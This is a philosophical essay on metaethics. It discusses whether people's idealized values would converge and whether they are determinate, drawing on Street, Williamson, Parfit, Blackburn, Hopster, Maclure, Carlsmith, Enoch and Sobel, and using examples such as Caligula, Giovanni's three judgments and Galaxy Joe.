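Williamson's discussion of two communities is more useful. Imagine that we use "good" for one natural property and a community with different attitudes uses it for a different one. In her 2006 paper, Street says that the two communities would be talking past each other and that neither would be making a mistake, so she doesn't count this as genuine realism. Williamson compares "good" with "water". Philosophers often imagine a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, called XYZ. If the inhabitants say "water is XYZ", they are right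 about their liquid, and we are right that ours is H2O. Nobody concludes that the chemistry of either liquid depends on what people think about it.

Williamson calls a property parochial if it is only of local interest. When a leopard catches an impala, the catch is good for the leopard and bad for the impala. If they could speak, both could truly say so without disagreeing. Similarly, two opposing armies can each call their own victory good, knowing that the enemy means something else by the word. Facts about what nourishes or kills an animal don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so they satisfy Street's definition of realism.

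He seems right about her definition, but parochial realism doesn't show that Caligula is mistaken. If Caligula's word "good" stands for whatever increases suffering, then "torture is good" is true when he says it, and that truth is mind-independent. To show that he is mistaken, a realist needs moral words that mean the same for everyone who uses them to guide a life. Williamson allows that there could be such words. He thinks reflection may remove our bias towards ourselves, our families and our nations, as physics gradually removed what was parochial from our picture of matter. Nothing in evolutionary theory limits how far this could go, but he calls it an open question how far it can.

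### Knowing what one ought to do

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts that realism of Williamson's kind is true. He argues that it wouldn't do what people have wanted it to do, because somebody who knew every fact about what she ought to do would still have to decide what to do. His example is a choice between killing one person and letting five die:

1. Suppose it is a fact that we ought to kill the one to save the five.
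2. There is also a rival property, which he calls "oughtTwin", that gives the opposite result, so we oughtTwin not to kill the one.
3. Someone who knows both facts can still wonder which of them to act on.
4. It is no help to add that we ought to act on what we ought to do, because we also oughtTwin to act on what we oughtTwin to do.

A realist might say that "ought" marks a real division in the world and its rival doesn't. Clarke-Doane borrows an answer from Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourites all happen to contain a particular chemical element. That community's word marks a deeper division in nature, but we wouldn't conclude that its members have better taste in food.

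Others reply that working out what one ought to do is the same thing as working out what to do. Clarke-Doane responds that if this claim states a fact about how knowledge settles a question, he can define an alternative notion of settling and raise the same problem again. If the claim instead expresses a commitment to act, then something other than knowledge has ended the deliberation.

Most people will find oughtTwin a strange thing to worry about. Someone who is sure she has most reason to save the five doesn't usually consider a made-up alternative, and if she did, we might suspect her of looking for an excuse. But the alternative wouldn't seem made up to Caligula. If oughtTwin requires causing as much suffering as possible, he already lives that way, and he could learn everything Parfit believed about reasons without changing his plans.

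Street has to answer this argument too. Clarke-Doane directs it at anyone who thinks that claims about what we ought to do state facts, and on Street's view they state facts about what follows from a person's values. He thinks people avoid the problem only if, like Gibbard, they treat thinking about what one ought to do as a way of deciding what to do.

### Blackburn's way of condemning Caligula

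Simon Blackburn belongs to this last group. He thinks moral claims express attitudes such as approval and disgust, and that we can say nearly everything realists want to say without their metaphysics. He calls this quasi-realism. It allows us to say that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if everyone thought it was fine. When we imagine a world in which people enjoy kicking dogs, we judge that world with our current attitudes, and we disapprove of it.

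Street argued in 2011 that quasi-realists who say some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks face the same question as realists about how evolution could have led us to the independent truth. Blackburn answers that nobody can assess all their values at once from outside them. He is practically certain that happiness is better than misery. He supposes that evolution and culture made him think so, and he is grateful to them. To check whether they misled him, he can examine one value at a time while relying on the rest.

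Blackburn also claims that Street must say a world in which we enjoyed cruelty to animals would be no worse than ours. That isn't fair, because she can condemn that world by her own values, just as he does. They differ over what to say to the people in it. On Street's view, whether someone there has reason to stop kicking dogs depends on that person's values. Blackburn can say the person ought to stop, because he is expressing his own attitude, not predicting what would move them.

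Blackburn can treat Caligula in the same way. He can sincerely say, without qualification, that Caligula ought to stop, while admitting that no argument would persuade him. This fits how people talk about tyrants better than Street's view does. As Kantymir reports, Blackburn thinks that good moral judges are sensitive to the right features of a situation in the right way. But "right" is a moral word here, so we apply it using our own values. Caligula can therefore use Blackburn's account to call us insensitive for not appreciating screaming, just as we can use it to say that he is wrong.

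### Whether a true standard would bring people together

Realists often do expect agreement. In the second volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit claims that we and other people would have similar normative beliefs if everyone met four conditions:

1. They knew all the relevant non-normative facts.
2. They used the same normative concepts.
3. They understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully.
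4. No distorting influence affected them.

Caligula, as described, meets the first condition. If he uses "good" as one of Williamson's parochial words, he fails the second, so his disagreement with us doesn't count against Parfit. But then Parfit's claim covers only people who share our concepts, not everyone who might want to torture people.

Parfit's argument depends mostly on the fourth condition. He can reasonably discount the opinions of people who profit from slavery, because they are bad judges of it. But if a distorting influence is anything that stops a person from recognizing the truth, the condition is a substantive idealization in Sobel's sense and guarantees agreement by definition. Parfit needs a list of distortions that we could identify without already knowing who is right. Any sensible list would include self-interest, vanity, fear and wishful thinking, and Gibbard's Caligula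 has none of them.

Real people provide a better test, and Nietzsche is the one who troubled Parfit. Nietzsche seems to have denied that suffering is bad in the way Parfit thought obvious, and to have been untroubled by great inequality. Parfit tried to explain most of this away. Sepielli thinks that Andrew Huddleston, another contributor to Singer's collection, succeeds in showing that Nietzsche was a more serious opponent than Parfit wanted him to be. But he offers Parfit a possible reply, that Nietzsche mostly asked which values are good for people to adopt, not which are correct. This may be right about Nietzsche, but a reading of one philosopher is only weak evidence about what most people would end up valuing.

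Parfit's claim is about beliefs. Even if he is right about all four conditions, it doesn't follow that people would want the same things. He distinguished the force of a reason from its power to motivate anyone, so he could allow that Caligula might believe his victims' agony is a decisive reason to stop, yet carry on anyway. Similarly, many people believe they should give more to charity but don't much want to.

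Whether such a Caligula would still be coherent depends on what we include in his values. If we follow Street and include judgments about reasons, his new judgment would conflict with everything else he values, and he would have to give something up. But he might give up the judgment, since it would be new and all his other values would still favor suffering. If we include only his desires, there is no conflict, because he has learned a truth that he doesn't care about.

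He might also never learn it. Everything he could test his judgments against favours torture. Reflection could lead him to the truth only if he had some ability to recognize that agony matters without relying on his other values. Parfit thought that human beings have such an ability. If he is right, realism explains well why they might come to agree. It gives us no reason to expect agreement from an agent who lacks the ability, although it does let us say that such an agent is missing something.

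Even if realism is true, people who have found the truth and care about it could still come into conflict. Williamson's two armies might know every truth about reasons, agree about what each side has reason to do, and still fight.

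## Agreement among humans as a contingent fact

Someone who accepts everything Street says about Caligula can still expect the idealized values of real people to agree. In her 2010 paper, as Guardo quotes it, Street attributes what human beings' reasons have in common to "contingent similarities in people's evaluative starting points and circumstances" and to a shared human nature (p. 370). Aubé Beaudoin (2019) translates more of the sentence into French in *Le constructivisme humien et les raisons des autres*. There, Street adds that the similarities in reasons may be numerous and very deep, and she appeals to human nature only insofar as there is such a thing.

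Street's remark explains where agreement would come from, but doesn't predict how much of it there is. On her view, human agreement is a little like sleeping at night. That habit has causes and is very widespread among people, but another species could lack it.

Street is more definite about extreme cases. In a 2016 passage that Maclure quotes in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (2020), she says that some conceivable agents have reason to exterminate an ethnic group, but that "most real life human beings have no such reasons" (p. 326). If we meet any who do, she adds, the rest of us have reason to band together and lock them up. This is a claim about what follows from the values of living people, so it needs evidence about them.

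### What people might share

Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, compares what people value with everything a coherent agent could value. In an example of Street's, such an agent could treat the fact that something is purple as a reason to scream at it. No human society does this, and nearly everyone agrees that a fire is a reason to keep your hand away. We rarely mention such obvious judgments, so we notice the arguments about abortion and overlook what both sides take for granted. Hopster attributes this agreement to our common evolutionary history, practices and institutions that many societies share, and a growing stock of common knowledge.

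The comparison is a useful corrective, but it sets a low standard for agreement, because even two opposing armies agree about fire and purple things. We need to know whether people also agree on the questions they fight about.

Julia Driver's substantive Humean constructivism holds that certain reasons apply to all social beings, because they follow from what is involved in evaluating things as a social being. In a passage that Aubé Beaudoin quotes (p. 177), she points to our capacity to sympathize with others, which supports norms of concern for them. On her view, our reasons still come from our attitudes, but in a "corrected" form. Hume similarly noticed that we feel more for people close to us but allow for this when we judge someone's character, much as we allow for distance when we judge the size of a ship.

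Like Korsgaard, Driver derives moral norms from a standpoint, but hers is the standpoint of a kind of creature that might never have existed. She doesn't think this matters, and Parfit quotes her remark that "finding comfort in necessity is relying on an illusion" (p. 175). She has a point, since a child whose parents love her is not made less safe by the possibility of parents who wouldn't.

Driver's argument depends largely on what counts as a social being. If a social being only has to live among others and evaluate things, Caligula is one, and Driver has to show that Caligula must care about the people around him. Korsgaard's argument ran into difficulty at the same step. If a social being is one that sympathizes with others, Caligula isn't one, but nearly all humans are, which is enough for a claim about actual people.

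The correction is harder to defend. Suppose a man feels more sympathy for his compatriots than for foreigners and thinks he should. He is making the kind of mistake someone makes about a distant ship only if he already accepts that nationality shouldn't count. If Driver includes impartiality in the correction, she is using what Sobel calls a substantive idealization. If she leaves the correction to each person's other values, people will agree only as far as they already want to be impartial.

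On Aubé Beaudoin's reading, Dale Dorsey makes the bolder claim that the values humans share are themselves a source of moral reasons, even for a coherent Caligula. Caligula would then have reasons that depend on values he lacks, and Street denies that anyone can have such reasons. Dorsey's claim also isn't needed to explain agreement among people who do have those values.

### What history adds

Maclure accepts Street's account of how morality began but thinks she neglects what happened afterwards. Evolution may explain why people look after their children and cooperate within groups. It also helps explain why they are often hostile to outsiders, so it can't fully explain how so many people came to believe in the equal dignity of all human beings.

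Maclure compares values to money and soccer tournaments, which depend on what people believe and do, although no individual can change them at will. He traces such values to what he calls historical intersubjectivity, the practices through which people establish common norms over time, especially protest and demands for rights. His main example is Canada's residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their communities and forbade them to speak their own languages. Few Canadians now defend the policy, and Maclure thinks they changed their minds largely because Indigenous peoples resisted, not because everyone else spontaneously thought harder about it.

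Because we all grow up among norms like these, Maclure calls an ideally coherent Caligula "conceivable, but highly improbable". He thinks one would arise only with some further cause, such as a mental illness or a personality disorder.

We can't tell what the residential schools imply about idealized values without knowing how the protests changed the people they persuaded. Those people may already have had values that counted against the schools but avoided thinking about it. Maclure quotes Michele Moody-Adams, who explains the persistence of slavery by people's willingness to ignore the suffering of others. If Canadians were ignoring suffering in this way, the protests made them do what coherence already required. But the protests may instead have given them new values. A perfectly coherent Canadian of 1950 might then have gone on supporting the schools, and today's agreement would depend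 on a struggle that could have gone the other way.

For many Canadians, the first explanation seems more likely. They already believed that parents should bring up their own children, and they had to make an exception to support the schools. It is less clear that the ancient Greeks, many of whom thought it natural to enslave defeated foreigners, had similar beliefs to draw on. Different societies have also had different struggles, so history can make people's values diverge as well as converge.

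### Agreement as a matter of degree

Hopster offers a way to describe how much agreement there is. He calls a judgment standpoint-invariant if it follows from different evaluative standpoints, and he thinks a moral judgment is more objective the more diverse those standpoints are. So a judgment that follows from the values of a million members of one sect may be less objective, in his sense, than one that follows from the values of a thousand people who have little else in common.

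His example is about bluefin tuna. Louis thinks that no human being has reason to order it, because the species is endangered. Laura orders it. She cares about endangered species but doesn't know that bluefin tuna is one of them, so Louis's judgment follows from her standpoint even though she disagrees with him. It may not follow from the standpoint of a diner who doesn't care whether species survive, so Louis could be right about most people but not everyone.

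How much people's idealized values converge can vary from one judgment to another. They might agree almost completely about torturing for fun but much less about eating tuna.

Hopster weakens the idea, though, by suggesting that we shouldn't regard fully coherent agents with very bizarre values as moral agents. This does little harm if we apply it only to Caligula, but if we apply it to real people whenever they dissent, we can make any judgment invariant by excluding everyone whose standpoint doesn't entail it.

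He also says that irresolvable moral conflicts may be rare in practice, since humans are hardly ever ideally coherent. But what follows from a person's values doesn't depend on whether she ever becomes coherent. Because coherence is rare, few people know what follows from their values, but that gives us no reason to think that the same things follow for everyone.

### From a possible Caligula to the living population

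An imaginary Caligula is not evidence that actual people disagree. A real one would show only that agreement isn't universal, since everyone else might still agree, including about how to treat him.

Inferring agreement from a shared nature is just as unsafe. In Hume's *A Dialogue*, one character describes customs that the ancients admired and his contemporaries would find shocking. He concludes that "fashion, vogue, custom, and law" are the main foundation of our moral judgments. According to Epoché Magazine (2024), this is a particular worry for Hume because he relies on human nature to explain why moral judgments converge, whereas a Kantian or a utilitarian can dismiss whole cultures as confused about morality. Hume's narrator replies that the Rhine and the Rhône rise in the same mountains and flow in opposite directions, both because of gravity. He means that the same principles underlie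 very different customs. That may be true, but people who share those principles can still reach different moral judgments.

Aubé Beaudoin examines whether evolution has given people enough values in common. He first defends the idea that it has against Berker's objection that people disagree too much about morality. People with the same values can disagree because they have different factual beliefs, or because it suits them. In an example he borrows from Enoch, a person who accepted a demanding form of utilitarianism would have to admit that she ought to give away nearly everything she owns, so she has a strong motive to find the theory unconvincing.

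Aubé Beaudoin also imagines a population whose only value is great respect for human life. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. He doesn't expect them all to reach the same verdict, and he uses this to show that people can share values and still disagree. That works as a reply to Berker, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that idealization will produce agreement. Better reasoning will correct anyone who has reasoned badly, but it won't end the disagreement if respect for life doesn't settle the question.

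He then finds more serious difficulties in the biology. It is very hard to show that any particular value is an adaptation. Incest avoidance may be the best-documented case. Some Taiwanese families used to adopt a girl and later marry her to their son, and these marriages often ended in divorce. Unrelated children who grew up together on Israeli kibbutzim also avoided marrying one another. Specialists still disagree about whether natural selection explains these patterns.

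Selection can also preserve several types within one species. In the marine crustacean *Paracerceis sculpta*, large males guard harems inside sponges, small males sneak in, and a third type gets in by imitating females. Human minds may vary in a similar way. Aubé Beaudoin cites a 2016 study that linked variants of the oxytocin receptor gene to how often participants gave utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. This is weak evidence, because studies linking single genes to complex behaviour have often failed to replicate.

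Aubé Beaudoin's last difficulty doesn't depend on anyone having special genes. Everyone might value survival, their children's welfare and the punishment of cheats, but to different degrees, just as almost everyone may be somewhat afraid of snakes, but some people feel only slightly uneasy and others are terrified. He thinks it unlikely that people all give such values the same importance, and he advises Humean constructivists to stop tying the weight of a reason to the strength of the value behind it.

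Street can't easily take this advice, because she uses the strength and centrality of a person's values to explain why Beth should refuse the chili. If strength settles conflicts within one person, people who hold the same values with different strengths can have different reasons.

A simple model, not Street's own, shows how much this might matter. Ines, Karl and Maya all value loyalty to family and fairness to strangers. Each person gives both values a weight, multiplies each weight by how much is at stake for the people concerned, and acts on the value with the larger result.

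| Person | Weight of family | Weight of strangers | Favours strangers when they have more at stake than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 51 | 49 | 1.04 times what the family has |
| Karl | 49 | 51 | 0.96 times what the family has |
| Maya | 90 | 10 | 9 times what the family has |

Ines and Karl rank the two values in opposite orders, but they disagree only when the stakes are nearly equal. Ines and Maya rank them in the same order and disagree far more often. If strangers have five times as much to lose, Ines helps the strangers and Maya helps her family. So when people can weigh each case separately, the relative weights they give the two values are a better guide to whether they will agree than the order in which they rank them.

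Small differences cause more disagreement when a conflict forces people to give up a principle altogether, because they also lose the support it gave to their other judgments. Nora and Felix both held the ban on causing human suffering most deeply. They reached opposite conclusions about eating meat only because they differed over which judgment they held next most deeply, the one about species or the one about meat.

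### Different values, conflicting aims and personal ideals

People can want incompatible things without having different values. But suppose Laura learns that bluefin tuna is endangered, thinks it over carefully and still doesn't care, while Louis does. They then have different values, because they give different answers to the question of whether the survival of a species matters.

Two parents each want the last place in a lifeboat for their own child, and both believe that parents should put their own children first. That judgment might follow from every human standpoint, which would make it as objective as any human judgment can be in Hopster's sense, but the parents would still be competing for the place. Further reflection won't help them, because neither is making a mistake. Their conflict comes partly from the value they share, since they could draw lots if both cared equally about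 the two children.

Many other differences are harmless. Mark Schroeder imagines Ronnie, who loves dancing and so has a reason to go to a party, and Bradley, who hates it and so has a reason to stay away. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, calls differences like this properly idiosyncratic, because it seems right that people should differ about such things. The same can be true of larger choices, such as which career to pursue or whom to marry.

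Kirwin argues that realists can accept all this. A botanist who walks into a professor's study notices a rare orchid, while the janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, and both things are really there. Likewise, people may be good at appreciating different things that are really valuable, so one person responds to classical music and another to the blues. If she is right, this variety isn't evidence against realism or convergence.

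One of her examples also shows how a personal ideal can come to harm others. It is Bernard Williams's imagined version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to make great art. His wife might agree that the paintings are magnificent and still object to his leaving.

People also disagree about which differences are matters of personal ideal. Maclure argues that coherence favours legalizing assisted dying in societies that already let patients refuse life-saving treatment and let doctors sedate the dying to relieve their pain. He also appeals to the idea that people should work out for themselves what a good death would be. Some opponents think nobody may help end a life, whatever the dying person's ideals. For them this is a difference in values, and they won't accept a solution that leaves each person to choose.

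### What would count as evidence

We would have more reason to expect agreement if moral disputes shrank when people learned the relevant facts, if people who began far apart changed their views in the same direction, or if societies with little contact arrived at the same norms. Aubé Beaudoin suggests the last of these may have happened with bans on murder and theft, since every society has to secure cooperation somehow. But many societies have applied such bans mainly to their own members, so they show less agreement about who deserves protection.

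We would have more reason to expect division if well-informed people still disagreed after understanding each other's arguments, and if each side could name a value it held more deeply than the other did. Maclure mentions a possible case, the dispute over exemptions for people with conscientious beliefs. He thinks equality, fairness and freedom of conscience sometimes require these exemptions, but he admits that political philosophers have reached no consensus.

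On the evidence so far, people with idealized values would probably agree in opposing cruelty for its own sake, because nearly everyone has many values that count against it. They seem much less certain to agree on how far to favour one's family over strangers, or how much animals matter, because people often share the relevant values but weigh them differently. Parfit expected agreement under ideal conditions and Carlsmith doubts it, but nobody has observed people under those conditions.

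Surveys of present opinion can't settle the matter, and some don't even measure what people value. Hopster reports a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright and colleagues in which most participants classified first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but treated it as an objective one in only 15% of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. These figures measure whether people think a question has a single right answer, not whether they would give the same answer after correcting their mistakes.

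Asking people directly for their moral opinions would still mislead us in both directions. We would record a disagreement between Laura and Louis, although they differ only over a fact about tuna, and an agreement between Nora and Felix about suffering, species and meat, although coherence would lead them to different conclusions. Asking more people the same questions wouldn't fix this. Researchers would have to find out how deeply people hold each value and what they give up when their values conflict, and even then they would be studying people who had reflected for only a few hours or days.

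## Whether one person's idealized values are determinate

Giving people unlimited time to reflect would help researchers only if each person's reflection had a single outcome. When we ask whether Louis's idealized values match Laura's, we assume that each of them has only one set. If Louis could reason equally well to several different sets, his idealized values are indeterminate.

### Carlsmith's doubts

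Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values" criticizes a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which had been his own best guess. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. The words "and because" exclude realists. They could agree that fully informed people value the right things, but they would say that the information showed those people what was valuable, not that their attitudes made it valuable.

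Carlsmith gives several examples of people whose values seem to need correcting. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but it is a simple robot with no feelings. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays for each swap of holiday tickets. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't.

Alfred wanted to please a real puppy, so more information is enough to correct his mistake. Francene has to change at least one of her preferences, but she may know everything about the three cities and still not know which one to change. Harriet has two conflicting desires, and it isn't obvious why the wish should take priority over the spite. Carlsmith suspects that people accept the view because they are thinking of mistakes like Alfred's, when most of the difficulty is in cases like Francene's and Harriet's.

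Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose program contains one goal, to maximize paperclips. We could make Clippy cleverer and check that its goal stayed the same, but we could learn what it values just by reading the program, without idealizing it. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such program. Idealization has to turn a person's tangle of attitudes into coherent values, so we can't tell a good idealization procedure from a bad one by checking whether it leaves her values unchanged.

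### Three judgments of equal weight

Giovanni, another of Carlsmith's characters, accepts three claims:

- (A) It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- (B) It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- (C) There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would give up C. Suppose instead that he holds all three equally deeply, and that nothing else he values favours one over another. He can then become coherent by giving up any one of them.

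| Keeps | Gives up | The drowning child | The distant child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | C | He must save the child | He may buy the suit |
| A and C | B | He must save the child | He must give the money |
| B and C | A | He may save the suit | He may buy the suit |

In the model that separated Nora, Felix and Ruth, giving each claim a depth of 4 makes every row total 8. Giovanni could therefore reach any of his three results without changing how deeply he holds the claims.

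An exact tie may be rare, and the slightest extra consideration would break it. But suppose Giovanni notices that one of his minor opinions depends on C, and he is still just as torn. That would suggest that A, B and C were never exactly tied, because there is no precise fact about how deeply he holds each one. This kind of indeterminacy could be common.

If the three coherent versions of Giovanni voted on the claims, they would restore the inconsistent set he started with. Each version accepts two of the claims, so A, B and C would each win by two votes to one. They would have more success voting on what to do. None of them would object if he ruined his suit saving the drowning child and then gave the price of a new one to save the distant child. So he can find something to do that every version accepts, even though they share no set of principles.

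The order in which he considers the claims can also determine the outcome. Suppose he takes them one at a time and accepts each unless it conflicts with those he has already accepted. He will always reject the last one. If he starts with his duty to save the drowning child and next accepts that distance makes no difference, he concludes that he must give the money. If he starts with his right to buy clothes and next accepts that distance makes no difference, he concludes that he may let the child drown.

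New experiences can have a larger effect. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. Suppose Rosa reads this novel and a doctor's memoir of a famine. If she reads the novel first, she will see the memoir as the story of a wasted life. If she reads the memoir first, she will devote herself to helping strangers and find the novel callous. Either way, she has read both books. A realist could say that one order leads her towards the truth, but an idealizing subjectivist has no independent truth to appeal to.

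Street can answer part of this. On her view, the order in which Giovanni thinks affects what he believes about his reasons, but not what they are. And if Rosa is already an altruist, knowing what the novel would do to her may give her a reason not to read it. But Street has no such answer to the tie, because Giovanni's values support all three results equally.

### Choosing a procedure

If different procedures produce different values, we need a way to choose between the procedures. Carlsmith first considers choosing without reference to anyone's attitudes, and the most natural candidate is to give the person full information. But nobody with a human brain could hold it all, so he imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, but he can't explain why to Carlsmith. He doesn't think the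 patterns of light are conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

Whether Galaxy Joe is right depends on whether the procedure that made him was the correct one, and a slightly different procedure might have made a Joe who preferred puppies. Carlsmith adds that Humeans should never have expected information to settle such conflicts, because they think even all the facts together can't tell us what to want for its own sake.

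Another option is to base the procedure on the person's actual attitudes. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. This option also protects those attitudes from criticism. If a man wants to stop reflecting early and keep his present beliefs, his idealized self will do so, and may never discover that some of those beliefs are false.

We could instead use the procedure she would choose once idealized, but we can't know which one that is until we have idealized her. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting system to choose a voting system. A person's approval of the procedure after going through it isn't enough either, because successful brainwashing can leave its victim grateful. We could have copies of the person check each step, perhaps ten copies thinking for a thousand years. But a hundred copies might catch mistakes that ten missed, and no number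 seems obviously sufficient.

Carlsmith's other complaint is that the view makes people passive. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have it. Then you should do whatever you would do in your current situation. You can't wait to find out what that is, because nothing will happen until you decide. Carlsmith thinks people have to make some decisions of this kind long before they are fully informed, such as which books to read or which of their hypothetical selves to trust.

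Carlsmith concludes that it is better to think of idealized selves as advisers we may choose to heed. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self's values. He keeps a fairly modest version of idealizing subjectivism, in which people can be wrong about how to get what they already value and can choose how far to defer to various imaginary versions of themselves. He considers this closer to existentialism than to realism.

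This seems right about ties. Like Sartre's young man, Giovanni can commit to one of the results, and Street can say the commitment then becomes part of his standpoint. It is less convincing as a general account. If people can reject whatever their reflection supports, it is hard to see how they could be wrong to reject it. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how these choices differ from arbitrary ones.

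Carlsmith also thinks we can tolerate a good deal of indeterminacy. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a man has to lose to count as bald. Similarly, none of Carlsmith's remotely plausible idealized selves wants to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks, so doing either would be a mistake for him.

### The soup and the salad

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, a paper in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, argues that conflicting judgments can leave a person without a reason for any of her options. For example, a customer in a café judges that she ought to have lunch, and she can have soup or salad but not both. She judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. She makes both judgments at once and knows that they conflict.

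Under Street's rule in the Rome case, judgments in such open conflict aren't genuine, so neither of the customer's judgments about the dishes gives her a reason. But most of us would say that she has some reason to have each dish and conclusive reason to have neither. Asking which judgment is deeper doesn't help, since she holds both equally and neither matters much to her.

The paper rejects five ways of avoiding this result:

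1. Judging that she ought to have the soup might imply judging that she has some reason to have it. But if the first judgment isn't genuine, nothing follows from it.
2. Her judgment that she ought to have lunch is genuine, and either dish would be enough to satisfy it. Perhaps people have some reason to take any sufficient means to their ends. But killing yourself is a sufficient means of ending your hunger, and most people are deeply convinced that they have no reason to do that. Street would have to let a very weak reason override this conviction.
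3. Street could say that a sufficient means gives a person a reason unless she judges that it doesn't. The paper argues that she would then have to allow the same exception for necessary means. A traveller who didn't know that only a plane could get her to Rome in time might see no reason to board one, and she would then lose her reason to go to Rome.
4. Having the soup or the salad is a necessary means to lunch, and a reason to do one of two things might imply some reason to do each. But suppose someone judges that she ought either to have lunch or to kill herself, so as to be rid of her hunger. She would then have some reason to kill herself, even if she has never judged that she does.
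5. Street could say that the result is less strange than it sounds, as she does with the coherent anorexic, to whom she imagines us finally saying "Go for it". But the anorexic isn't confused and the customer is. Telling the customer to go ahead and have no lunch would be unreasonable.

The last objection is unfair to Street. The paper concedes in a footnote that she can derive a reason to have the soup or the salad, so on her theory the customer should eat one of them and only lacks a separate reason for each dish. The customer is also odd, because she knows that both dishes are tasty and filling but doesn't treat this as a reason to choose either. Anyone who values tasty food would already have some reason to have both.

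The problem looks more serious for Giovanni. If he notices the conflict and goes on asserting A, B and C, the same reasoning implies that none of the three is a genuine judgment, so he loses the reason that A gave him to save the drowning child. Street can reply that he presumably cares about children in other ways and so still has a reason to save the child. Nearly everyone does care in other ways, but that doesn't settle whether he also has to give up his suits for distant children.

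### Enoch's question and Sobel's answer

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks why theories that base value on attitudes should idealize those attitudes. It makes sense to check your watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If whatever the watch showed were the right time, you would have no such reason to check. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in the second situation. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but doing so leads to implausible conclusions. Idealized desires lead to better conclusions, but the usual reason for idealizing assumes a truth independent of desires.

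Enoch also rejects two other reasons subjectivists could give for idealizing. The first is that idealized desires give the right answers, but he objects that many theories could be made to fit those answers. The second is that we idealize in ordinary life, for example by imagining an option vividly before choosing it. Enoch replies that we do this because we implicitly believe in independent values and are trying to detect them. He allows that subjectivists can appeal to this practice if they openly propose to revise the ordinary understanding of value.

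Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that idealizing does track something independent, which is what each option would really be like, not its value. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between flavours and vary the order she tries them in, without anyone deciding beforehand which flavour ought to win. If a woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart because of a false picture of their life together, her desire is, in a sense, not for the marriage as it would really be. Sobel thinks this gives subjectivists a reason of their own to prefer informed desires.

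He adds that someone rigging a theory to give the right answers would be unlikely to choose full information, since critics complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want. He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point for subjectivists. We don't feel that a good is alien to us just because we haven't tried it yet, and visitors to a town happily ask locals where to eat.

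In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again objected that these theorists privilege some of our responses over others. Sobel has shown that informed desires fit their objects better, but someone can still ask why a better fit gives a desire more authority. Sobel replies that it would look much stranger to prefer the desires that fit worse. That is a good reason to choose informed desires over uninformed ones, but it doesn't help when equally informed desires conflict. Harriet may know exactly what her colleague's suffering would be like, but she can't use that knowledge to decide whether to side with her spite or with her wish to be rid of it.

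The order of experiences is also harder to correct for when comparing whole lives than when tasting ice cream. A taster can change the order to cancel out the effect of toothpaste. But as Sobel had argued in earlier work, nobody can compare all her possible first kisses by experiencing them, because only one could be the first. Some subjectivists try to avoid the problem by measuring how well each life satisfies the desires that the person has in that life. Sobel notes that nobody then has to hold several lives in mind at once. This makes the lives easier to compare, but Rosa still couldn't use it to choose which person to become if both would be equally satisfied.

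### Whether Street's appeal to coherence avoids the problem

Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked that idealization can play different roles in a subjectivist theory. Most full-information theories give authority to what a person would want if she knew and had experienced far more than she does. Street instead asks what follows from the person's present values, given the facts. The peanuts in the chili matter to Beth because she already wants to live. On Street's view, nobody has to predict what Beth would want after learning everything, so Galaxy Joe's opinions have no special authority.

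Correcting someone's values in this way is like correcting the arithmetic in her budget. The right total depends only on the amounts she has entered, and we can find it without assuming any independent truth about how much she should spend. Street can therefore explain why she corrects factual errors and incoherence without relying on the kind of truth that Enoch says idealizers need. This explanation works best with Street's 2010 account, on which reasons follow from a standpoint. Street's 2006 paper refers to what a person would judge in reflective equilibrium. If that means the state the person would actually reach by reflecting, those judgments could again depend on the order in which she considered things.

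Enoch could still ask why Street lets deep judgments overrule shallow ones. He asked a similar question of Donald Hubin, who gives authority only to what a person actually wants for its own sake. Street answers that a person is to be identified with her deepest values, but Berker has objected that this is a normative claim.

Carlsmith also asks why coherence should be able to eliminate any of a person's other values if it is just one of the many things they care about. Street can answer that coherence is part of what judging is, not an optional value. That is convincing when the conflict is obvious. But Giovanni might hold A, B and C for years without noticing that they conflict, and still be making genuine judgments.

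Street's theory implies that Giovanni must give up at least one of the three, but it doesn't determine which. If a budget lists the rent as 900 on one page and 1,000 on another, there is an error, but you need the lease to know which figure to correct. On Street's view, Giovanni has nothing like a lease to check, so she avoids most of Enoch's objection but not the indeterminacy.

### Agreement between people with several possible outcomes

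Indeterminacy could make agreement easier. Suppose Clara holds A and C deeply and B only lightly, so her only coherent result is that she must give the money. One of Giovanni's three results is the same. He could therefore come to agree with her without making a mistake, although nothing requires him to.

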